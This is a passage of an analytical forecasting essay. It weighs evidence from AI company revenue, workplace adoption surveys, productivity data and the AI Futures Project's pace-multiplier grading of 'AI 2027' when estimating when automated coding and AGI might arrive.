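| End of July | Anthropic | More than $65 billion |
| September | OpenAI | Almost $50 billion |
| End of October | Anthropic | About $81 billion |
| End of November | OpenAI | About $50 billion |

The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). From May to July, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by about seven in a year. From July to October, growth slowed to a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year.

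Growth in Anthropic's actual revenue slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic, First Read* (Collins, 2026) points out that the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the quarter before. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would still be 4.7 times as high after a year.

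In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to how Anthropic's models compared with its competitors' models. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Some observers also think customers use less AI in summer. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the October figure fits this. In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, Ehsan (2026) describes a surprisingly large rise within one month but adds that Anthropic warned that growth might slow sharply.

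At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's internal target. Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualized revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Both accounts can be true, because the plateau Forlini describes began only after the third quarter ended.

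During the two months of OpenAI's plateau, OpenAI released a new model, Google and Amazon released well-received models, and Anthropic was growing in October. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI might still have taken the plateau as a sign that AI progress had stalled. When several companies offer similar products, each company's revenue depends on how its model compares with the others, so all the models can improve without any one company earning more.

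### From revenue to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's revenue method starts from models' combined benchmark scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August the project put the best model at 161 and the rate of improvement at 15 points a year. It found that the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer had risen about tenfold for every 15 points:

future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained / 15).

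The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when an Automated Coder has just arrived. The formula converts this revenue into a score, and the project's model of AI progress converts the score into a date. Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar lets the forecast adjust if AI speeds up AI research or if companies build data centres more slowly.

At 15 points a year, the formula implies that revenue keeps growing tenfold a year. The project expects growth to slow soon and uses a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. The table shows how many months Anthropic's revenue would take to grow from $81 billion to each of three possible thresholds if the growth rate stays constant.

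| Growth in a year | Months to $300 billion | Months to $1 trillion | Months to $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| 6 times | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| 2.4 times, as from July to October | 18 | 34 | 50 |

The revenue threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the world's programmers cost their employers $1.8 trillion a year and AI can do half of their work. AI companies would earn $45 billion a year if they charged 5% of what that work used to cost, and $450 billion if they charged 50%. Anthropic has already passed $45 billion. The price companies can charge depends on how many rivals offer an equally good model, which has little to do with how capable the models are. A company might also reach the Automated Coder milestone internally before it sells the model to anyone.

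The choice of threshold also affects the forecast date much more for revenue than for coding uplift. Raising the revenue threshold from $300 billion to $3 trillion delays the date by 12 to 32 months. This is part of the reason the project gives more weight to uplift.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration can be used to test the link between capability and revenue. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast after October 2025 as before, and revenue kept a fixed relationship to capability, annual revenue growth would have risen from tenfold to hundredfold. Even METR's lower figure of 1.4x, for models from all developers, would imply about 25-fold growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so either the relationship is looser than the formula suggests or METR's figure is too high. Customers may also need time to find uses for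 better models, in which case some of the growth is still to come.

Falling prices could weaken the link between revenue and AI use, but so far they have had little effect on Anthropic's growth. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. If competition forces larger cuts, customers could use far more AI while revenue hardly rises.

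Computing power may matter more. An AI company divides its compute between customers and its own research, and the project acknowledges that its method ignores changes in this division. Anthropic already seems short of compute. In the third quarter it bought capacity at short notice, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan reports that this capacity costs Anthropic significantly more than capacity under long-term contracts. Tenfold growth would take Anthropic's annualized revenue to about $810 billion by October 2027. It has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September, nearly all of it on compute. To grow tenfold, it would have to buy much more compute than that or earn several times as much from the same amount.

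The division of compute is an even bigger problem if the self-acceleration view is correct. A company close to automating its own research might well keep more compute for itself and sell less. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. Its revenue growth could therefore slow as its research sped up, and the method would give a later date when it should give an earlier one.

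Tenfold growth also can't last long. Two more years of it would take Anthropic's revenue to $8.1 trillion, about a quarter of American GDP. An AI that could do most jobs might earn that much, but one that only writes software could not, because employers don't spend that much on software.

Revenue from coding products would be a better indicator than total company revenue, which includes chat subscriptions and other uses that have little to do with automating programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million in early September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. The AI Futures Project mentioned the later figure when explaining why its forecasters had moved their dates earlier. The fivefold rise shows that programmers quickly found the product useful, but it is much weaker evidence about whether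 AI could replace them.

### Which growth the rival views can explain

Revenue on this scale is strong evidence against the claim that AI has little practical use. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic over twelve months, and about 250 had each generated at least $10 million. Some may be paying for experiments they will later abandon, but usage charges stop when people stop using the product.

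None of the four main views includes that claim, and all of them can explain fast growth. On the self-acceleration view, growing revenue pays for the compute needed to automate research. On the steady-trend view, capability keeps improving and customers keep paying for it. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough can say that software has many well-defined tasks and that doing them is worth a lot of money. Someone who expects slow diffusion can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $131 billion is only about 0.4% of American GDP, and that new products often grow fast while they are small.

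Only growth much faster or much slower than most people expect would separate these views. The question about the fourth quarter of 2027 uses a threshold of $125 billion, which requires the two companies' revenue to grow nearly fourfold in about a year, and doubling the threshold would require almost eightfold growth. The probabilities below are rough guesses at what each view implies.

| View | At least $125 billion in the quarter | At least $250 billion in the quarter |
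|---|---|---|
| Self-acceleration | 55% | 20% |
| Steady trend | 40% | 6% |
| Missing breakthrough | 25% | 3% |
| Slow diffusion | 20% | 1% |

Reaching $125 billion would favour self-acceleration over the steady trend by only 1.4 to 1, and over slow diffusion by about 2.8 to 1. Reaching $250 billion would favour it over the steady trend by about 3 to 1, and over slow diffusion by about 20 to 1. The higher figure amounts to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP, from two companies only five years after ChatGPT's release, which would be very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI takes decades to spread. A defender of that idea could still say that businesses were spending the money without becoming more productive, but not that they were slow to adopt AI. Even believers in self-acceleration should consider this outcome unlikely, though, so missing the higher threshold would favour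 slow diffusion over self-acceleration by only about 1.2 to 1.

If OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue were still about $33 billion a quarter in late 2027, people who expect either self-acceleration or steady progress would have to explain why much better models had brought in no more money. They might blame a price war, or say that the companies had kept their compute for research. Anthropic already discloses how much revenue it loses to price cuts. If it and OpenAI also disclosed what share of their compute serves customers, outsiders could check both explanations. OpenAI's two flat months are much weaker evidence than a flat year for both companies would be, because customers who were disappointed with GPT-6.2 could switch to Claude.

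## Adoption at work and effects on the economy

Revenue figures show how much customers pay for AI, but a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. Surveys of companies and workers show how widely people use AI and what they get out of it. Results from 2026 range from 14% to almost 90%, mainly because the surveys measure different things.

### What counts as adoption

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a recent result from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which runs every two weeks. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks AI use among American employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey of managers and staff. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption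 in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares some of these figures with one from Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what its customers buy.

| Who | What counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US businesses that use Ramp | Paid for an AI product in September | 56% | Benaich |
| Firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | Actively use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
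| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | AI has added something to operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| US employees | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees | Use AI at work every day | 16% | Gallup |
| US employees whose employers have implemented AI | Strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done | 14% | Gallup |

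The surveys count different companies, which explains much of the spread among the company figures. Imagine a town with 99 shops of five workers each and one company with 505 workers. If only the large company uses AI, 1% of the town's businesses have adopted it, but that one business employs just over half of the town's workers. The Census figure gives small firms the same weight as large ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the same survey that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI this autumn, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. In McKinsey's survey, over a third of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

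Ramp's figure covers only Ramp's customers and counts any that made even one small payment for AI in the month. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as the share of "all businesses" that paid for AI. A forecaster who asked about "the share of US businesses using AI" could find that the answer was already 25% or 56%.

Changes in survey wording can shift the measured adoption rate as much as a year of growth. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the Census share of businesses using AI as 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau had been asking whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The share took roughly another year to rise the next seven points. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked since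 19 October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison hopes the note will prevent confusion, but a careful forecasting question would still specify the survey wording and say what happens if it changes again.

In 2025 Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question about whether employers have implemented AI, so older answers to that question aren't comparable. It reports no such change to its question about how often employees use AI, so those answers are better for measuring growth. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that in the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. A year later, the share using it at least a few times a year had grown by about a sixth and the share using it daily by more than half, as existing users made AI a habit faster than new people tried it.

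Even so, typical use is light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Time at Work* that 55% of American workers used AI less than once a month in summer 2026. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

### From hours saved to profit and GDP

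In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but 37% reported an effect on profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The share of organisations that credited AI with at least 5% of profit and considered its impact significant was also flat, at about 6%. The first figure alone could miss growing gains, because it counts a company that earns 0.1% more the same as one that earns 10% more. The survey ended in early June, so it missed the stronger models that appeared later in the year.

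Individual workers' gains from AI can disappear before they reach a company's accounts. Colleagues may have to spend more time checking the extra work, as Chen and Stratton found with code. Competition may force the company to pass its savings on to customers. AI also costs money, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of it.

The gap is even larger in national productivity figures. If the 9% of workers who save the most time each save ten hours a week, that averages 0.9 hours per worker across the whole workforce. This group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved, so the total would be between 0.9 and 1.8 hours per worker, or about 2% to 4.5% of a 40-hour week. But the economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thinks AI may have added only about half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019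 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Workers may be overestimating their savings, as METR's developers did, or spending the time on things that add little to output.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on productivity. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

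AI's effect on GDP is easier to see, but so far it comes mostly from building data centres and from rising share prices. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the stock market boom is included. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP.

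Another estimate looks larger because it expresses one quarter's growth as an annual rate. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists credited AI spending with 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualized growth in early 2026. Over three months, that adds less than 0.2% to the level of GDP. Neither estimate measures whether AI is useful, because building data centres raises GDP even if nobody ever finds a use for the chips. A forecaster should therefore not count this growth as evidence that AI is transforming the economy.

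Productivity would be a better test, but only large effects would show up quickly. Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. After two years, output per hour would be 3% higher at 1.5% growth, 5% higher at 2.5% and 21% higher at 10%. An ordinary business cycle could hide the difference between 3% and 5%, but a 21% increase would be obvious.

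Furman's reasons for optimism also make the near-term productivity figures hard to interpret. He thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have learned to use AI well and gained a lot. Most barely use it, and some are temporarily less productive because their staff spend time working out what to do with it. If he is right, productivity figures could be weak just before they become strong.

### The argument for slow diffusion

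*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that run at different speeds: researchers develop methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and institutions adopt those applications. Because benefits and harms come mainly from use, Kapoor and Narayanan expect large economic effects to take decades, however fast research becomes.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws its evidence mostly from work where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, which had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing at each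 stage only as far as safety allowed. Regulation slows adoption further. Early use of chatbots was also limited. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples concern the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. In one study, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The paper argues that AI spreads this fast because it is general and resembles a human assistant, which people already know how to consult. It also rejects the idea that self-driving cars show a fixed speed limit. Teenagers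 learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only show that AI needs too much data to learn, and future AI may need less.

Each side has good evidence about a different kind of use. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan counts as an adopter in a survey but still makes the decision. This is consistent with the prediction that institutions will be slow to let AI make such decisions. But it also shows that consultation can spread without an institution's approval, so slow purchasing by hospitals is a poor guide to how much AI influences medicine.

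The slow-diffusion view predicts that over the next few years many people will use AI while profit, productivity and employment change little, especially where errors are dangerous. Results up to December 2026 fit this well. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. But adoption has been a little faster than businesses expected. The Census share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

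### Why these figures say little about when AGI arrives

The self-acceleration view depends on AI speeding up research at a handful of companies. If those companies employ 50,000 people, about 0.03% of America's roughly 160 million workers, AI could take over all their jobs without changing any of Gallup's percentages. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models better than anyone and use new ones immediately. In its reply, the AI Futures Project names only two other groups whose adoption matters much to its scenario, the government and the military, and accepts that factories would be slower to change.

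Both camps also predicted slow adoption elsewhere, since they agreed in their joint essay that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Suppose a believer in self-acceleration gives an 80% chance that the Census share will still be below 40% at the end of 2027, and a believer in slow diffusion gives 90%. A share below 40% would then favour slow diffusion by only about 1.1 to 1. The two camps would differ far more about the years after AGI, when one expects the economy to change very quickly and the other expects the usual delays.

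Slow adoption could become a bigger problem for forecasts of near-term AGI if it continued while models' test scores kept rising. If AI is as easy to employ as a human assistant, employers should quickly adopt an AI that can do a whole job. A long delay would suggest that AI still needs too much help, as the missing-breakthrough view holds. But this would be evidence about ordinary jobs, and AI might still automate AI research first because its developers are good at giving it that help.

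Wide adoption is equally weak evidence that AGI is close. Nearly all office workers use spreadsheets, and nobody expects spreadsheets to replace them. The Census share could reach 60% because every word processor had added a button for summarising documents. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's findings that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make. Saving time on these tasks is a real benefit, but a tool can provide it without being able to do anyone's job.

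### Measuring how much people hand over

A better indicator would measure how much work people give to AI without supervising it. McKinsey asks whether organisations are "scaling" AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out several steps themselves. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. This tracks unsupervised work more closely than the number of chatbot users does, but an employee may still approve every step an agent takes. Researchers could ask organisations what share of their AI's work takes effect before anyone has read it, and whether that includes payments, messages to customers or changes to important records.

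Surveys could also ask how long the last task each person gave to AI would have taken without it, and how long the AI worked before anyone checked on it. The answers would be in the same units as METR's time horizons. If the best models can finish a 40-hour week's work but the typical worker hands over ten-minute jobs, the gap is a factor of 240. A gap that kept widening for years would support slow diffusion. If people soon delegated whole days of work, messy as well as tidy, that would be evidence against both the slow-diffusion and missing-breakthrough views. The average task length should include only tasks whose results the user accepted without redoing the work, since people can delegate long tasks that the AI then fails.

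Newman's list of indicators includes an assistant that adapts to a job as a new employee would, without special set-up. Comparing the use of agents at large and small companies is an indirect way to watch for one. Unlike large companies, most small ones have no technical staff who can connect an agent to their systems. In McKinsey's survey, the gap widened as the share of large organisations scaling agents rose to 40% and the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Cost doesn't seem to explain this, because organisations of all sizes were about equally likely to say that it limited their use of AI. Small companies may have less work that suits agents, but they should still start to catch up if a general assistant works from the first day.

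Replacement of roles is the hardest evidence to explain away if it is measured properly, but announced layoffs are a poor measure of it. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and they can replace people without announcing layoffs by not hiring anyone when workers leave. Timing is another problem, because companies tend to save layoffs caused by automation for recessions, according to Goldman Sachs research described in Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the present period of little hiring and little firing to last another year.

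Asking companies about their total workforce avoids some of these problems, because the total also reflects jobs they left unfilled. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Census results are similar. About 2% of all businesses, or roughly 11% of those using AI, said last winter that AI had reduced their employment. Slightly more, 2.3%, said it had increased their employment.

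McKinsey's respondents are now more confident, with 39% expecting a decline. If they overestimate by as much as last time, about 17% will report one in 2027. A useful threshold should be well above that:

> Will at least 30% of respondents to McKinsey's 2028 survey on the state of AI report that AI reduced their organisation's total workforce over the past year? As in the 2026 survey, the figure covers organisations that regularly use AI, and only reductions of at least 3% count. If McKinsey publishes no such figure by 31 December 2028, the question resolves using the Census Bureau's most recent survey on the subject since November 2027. It then resolves Yes if at least 5% of US businesses reported that AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months, and No if fewer did. If neither figure exists, the question is void.

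Someone who expects self-acceleration might give this a 50% chance, compared with 35% for someone who expects the steady trend, 20% for someone who expects a missing breakthrough to matter, and 10% for someone who expects slow diffusion. On these rough guesses, a Yes would favour self-acceleration over slow diffusion by 5 to 1, but over the steady trend by only 1.4 to 1. A No would favour slow diffusion over self-acceleration by 1.8 to 1.

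A recession would weaken the test. If one began in 2027, companies might carry out several years of postponed cuts at once. The chance of a Yes might rise to 65% under self-acceleration and 30% under slow diffusion, and a Yes would then favour self-acceleration by only about 2 to 1. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of a Yes separately for a recession and for continued growth, before they know which will happen.

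## Grading the indicators and revising the date

Once several near-term predictions have resolved, a forecaster has to use the results to revise the headline date. The AI Futures Project does this by estimating how fast events have moved along the path it predicted in *AI 2027* and rescaling the later dates to match. Counting hits and misses is a poor method because it treats a prediction that came true two months late the same as one that never came true.

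### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo express the result as a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. To rescale a date, divide its distance from the start of the forecast by the multiplier:

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / multiplier.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from January to December 2027, or 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, takeoff would start about 32 months after publication and end about 51 months after. It would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and last about a year and a half instead of one year.

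A single indicator can be graded the same way. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion. The same rise took two or three months in the scenario, and the project scored valuation at 44%.

The method works only if events roughly follow the predicted path. If they don't, Lifland and Kokotajlo would not calculate a multiplier.

### What the two gradings found

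The February 2026 grading covered predictions up to the end of 2025 and put the overall pace at about 65%.

| Area | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading company | About $20 billion, against $18 billion predicted | Slightly above 1 |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion about four months late | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | In line with a typical run of the project's 2025 model that matches the scenario's dates | 1.04 |
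| SWE-bench Verified (500 real programming problems) | 74.5% by mid-2025, against 85% predicted, from a start of 72% | About 0.2, counting points gained |
| Computing power | Mostly as predicted, though probably no training run was much larger than GPT-4.5's | Near 1 |
| Speedup of AI software research | About the level that the authors had originally assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |

Even the time-horizon score depends on the version of the forecast. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, and the pace measured against it was 0.66 instead of 1.04.

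In August the project put the overall pace at 70–90% and used 75% for its calculations. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, and valuations had roughly caught up by spring. The speedup of software research still scored far below the other measures. The biggest miss was public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey the project had chosen.

The list of predictions had also changed. The new list omits the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it has separate grades for the speedups from public and internal models. The omissions removed one of the worst results, from the benchmarks, and some of the best, from compute. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from the new list instead of faster progress. Scoring both dates with both lists would show how much of the rise is due to the change in list.

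The authors also graded the scenario's descriptions of events. In February they thought most were on pace. In August they thought the chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They thought the next chapter was less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a high priority.

### How averaging changes the date

Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concerned compute, so a plain average of all 15 gives compute nearly half the weight. The grading averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

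Suppose the seven compute predictions average 1 and the other eight average 0.53. The mean of all 15 is 0.75, but if compute is one of five equally weighted categories and the other four average 0.53, the result is 0.62. A forecaster who weights by category would therefore expect AGI later than one who averages all 15 predictions, even with the same evidence.

| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
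|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | February, lowest average by category | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | February, headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | February, mean of individual predictions; August, central figure | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | February, median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | August, top of the range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

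The February results alone could put the start anywhere from May 2027 to April 2028, depending on how they are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave compute less weight because they are fairly sure how much of it companies will have, but much less sure what a given amount will achieve. That is a good reason, but weighting the categories equally is also a choice. A forecaster should set the weights when making the predictions and give the most weight to whatever the headline date depends on most.

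### A low score from a revised baseline

The date in *AI 2027* depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. Critics of the February grading therefore argued that the 17% score for this speedup should count for more than the 65% average, which partly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. If the speedup had half the weight and everything else averaged 75%, the overall pace would be 46%, and takeoff would begin in early 2029.

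The authors replied that the speedup had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published its first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, and they assumed too high a speedup for early 2025. The actual speedup only reached that level by the end of the year. One of them wrote in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's grading that this arguably made the score unfairly harsh.

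As an invented example, suppose the authors estimated the speedup at 1.10x in April 2025 and predicted 1.30x by December, but later learned that it was 1.00x in April and 1.13x in December. The speedup increased by 0.03 from the assumed start, or 15% of the predicted 0.20, but by 0.13 from the true start, or 65%.

Both numbers are useful, but they affect the date differently. A lower growth rate delays later milestones more than earlier ones, while a lower starting point delays them all by the same amount if growth is exponential. For example, if the part of the speedup above 1x doubles every five months and is half as large as people thought, every later milestone moves back by five months. So the authors were right that 17% is a misleading measure of pace, and the critics were right that the scenario was further behind on its central quantity than the average suggested. Nobody can measure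 this speedup directly, so a later estimate could change the score again.

### Whether one multiplier fits an accelerating path

A single multiplier assumes that events will lag behind the scenario by the same proportion throughout. The two gradings suggest that the proportion changes. The nine months to the end of 2025 covered about 5.9 months of the scenario, or 65% of the predicted pace. The 16 months to August 2026 covered 12, or 75%. The last seven of those months therefore covered about 6.1, or 88%, although the changed list of predictions may account for part of the increase.

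On these figures, progress in August 2026 had reached the level the scenario predicted for April 2026, a delay of four months. If the delay stays at four months, takeoff will run from May 2027 to April 2028. If it keeps growing in proportion, takeoff will run from August 2027 to December 2028. The case for using the multiplier therefore depends on whether the delay came from a wrong starting point or from slower growth.

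A larger problem is that the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over the research. Suppose the scenario fits five years of progress at the 2026 pace into that year. If AI never speeds up research much, real progress could run at 90% of the scenario's pace until the end of 2026, then take more than five years to cover the scenario's final year. Good scores before the acceleration are therefore compatible with the steady-trend view, under which scores would drop sharply afterwards.

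Time horizons may already have started to fall behind for this reason. A typical path with the scenario's dates reaches an 80% horizon of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR's latest 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and if the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, it is about 10 hours. The same ratio gives an 80% horizon of 1.25 hours at the end of 2025, when horizons were on schedule. The path therefore required 6.6 doublings in 2026, but the estimated horizon doubled about three times. An indicator that scored 1.04 for 2025 would score a little under 0.5 for 2026, or somewhat more if doublings on the path were slower early in the year. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

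Horizons are behind the scenario's predicted path, but research speed is ahead of it. METR's November report implied that AI was contributing more to the pace of progress than the scenario had predicted for that date. Averaging the two indicators would misleadingly suggest that events are near the predicted path. The scenario's later dates depend on faster research, so METR's estimate matters more for them than horizons do, but it is also much harder to check.

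Some causes of delay are predictable. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. Including this slowdown in their model moved the 65% forecast for takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How far to move the date

The forecasters gave the multiplier little weight when they revised their dates. In August, a pace of 75% implied that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, but Kokotajlo moved his date only one month earlier because of it, to November 2027. His model's answer was therefore about December, and he moved roughly a quarter of the way from there to mid-2027.

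Lifland used the same grading but kept a median of January 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives his 80% interval as June 2027 to October 2070, so the multiplier's date is close to the earliest he considered likely. Kokotajlo's interval ran only from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland adds time for undiscovered mistakes in the model, as he did in 2025, when the project's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028 and his own median was 2030. He now thinks his date was the better one.

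A forecaster should compare the multiplier with the pace they expected, which may be well below 1. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an *AI 2027* author wrote that about 80% of their probability had been on slower progress than the scenario's. The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while Lifland's median was mid-2030, 63 months after publication. His median therefore implied a pace of about 0.37. For him, a score of 0.65 or 0.75 was faster than expected and thus evidence for an earlier date, although anyone who read *AI 2027* as a median forecast would have seen it as slower than expected.

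The authors also warned in February that the end of 2026 would probably be too early to say with high confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027. A multiplier for events before takeoff can help estimate when takeoff would start, but it can't show whether takeoff will happen.

### How other forecasters did

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

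| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Value known when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
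| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with two almost exactly right, two too low and one too high. Forecasts of outcomes outside the laboratory had larger errors. Revenue was nearly twice its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own median forecast.

An outdated baseline caused part of the revenue error. The survey gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents started from a wrong baseline, as the AI Futures Project did with its speedup, but they also badly underestimated growth.

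In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found larger errors in forecasts that ran to the end of 2026. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and models passed 50% a year early. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours was much better.

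His title is a little too sweeping. The AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, later that year, predicted a lower score for the end of 2026. He was still more optimistic than most of his panel. The typical panelist underestimated AI, but a group that already expected rapid progress did not on most benchmarks.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated low scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. On a steady exponential, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects a score of 10% to reach only 12% in that time will forecast far too little progress. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he thinks his forecasts have been more accurate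 since. His forecast that leading companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 may instead be too high.

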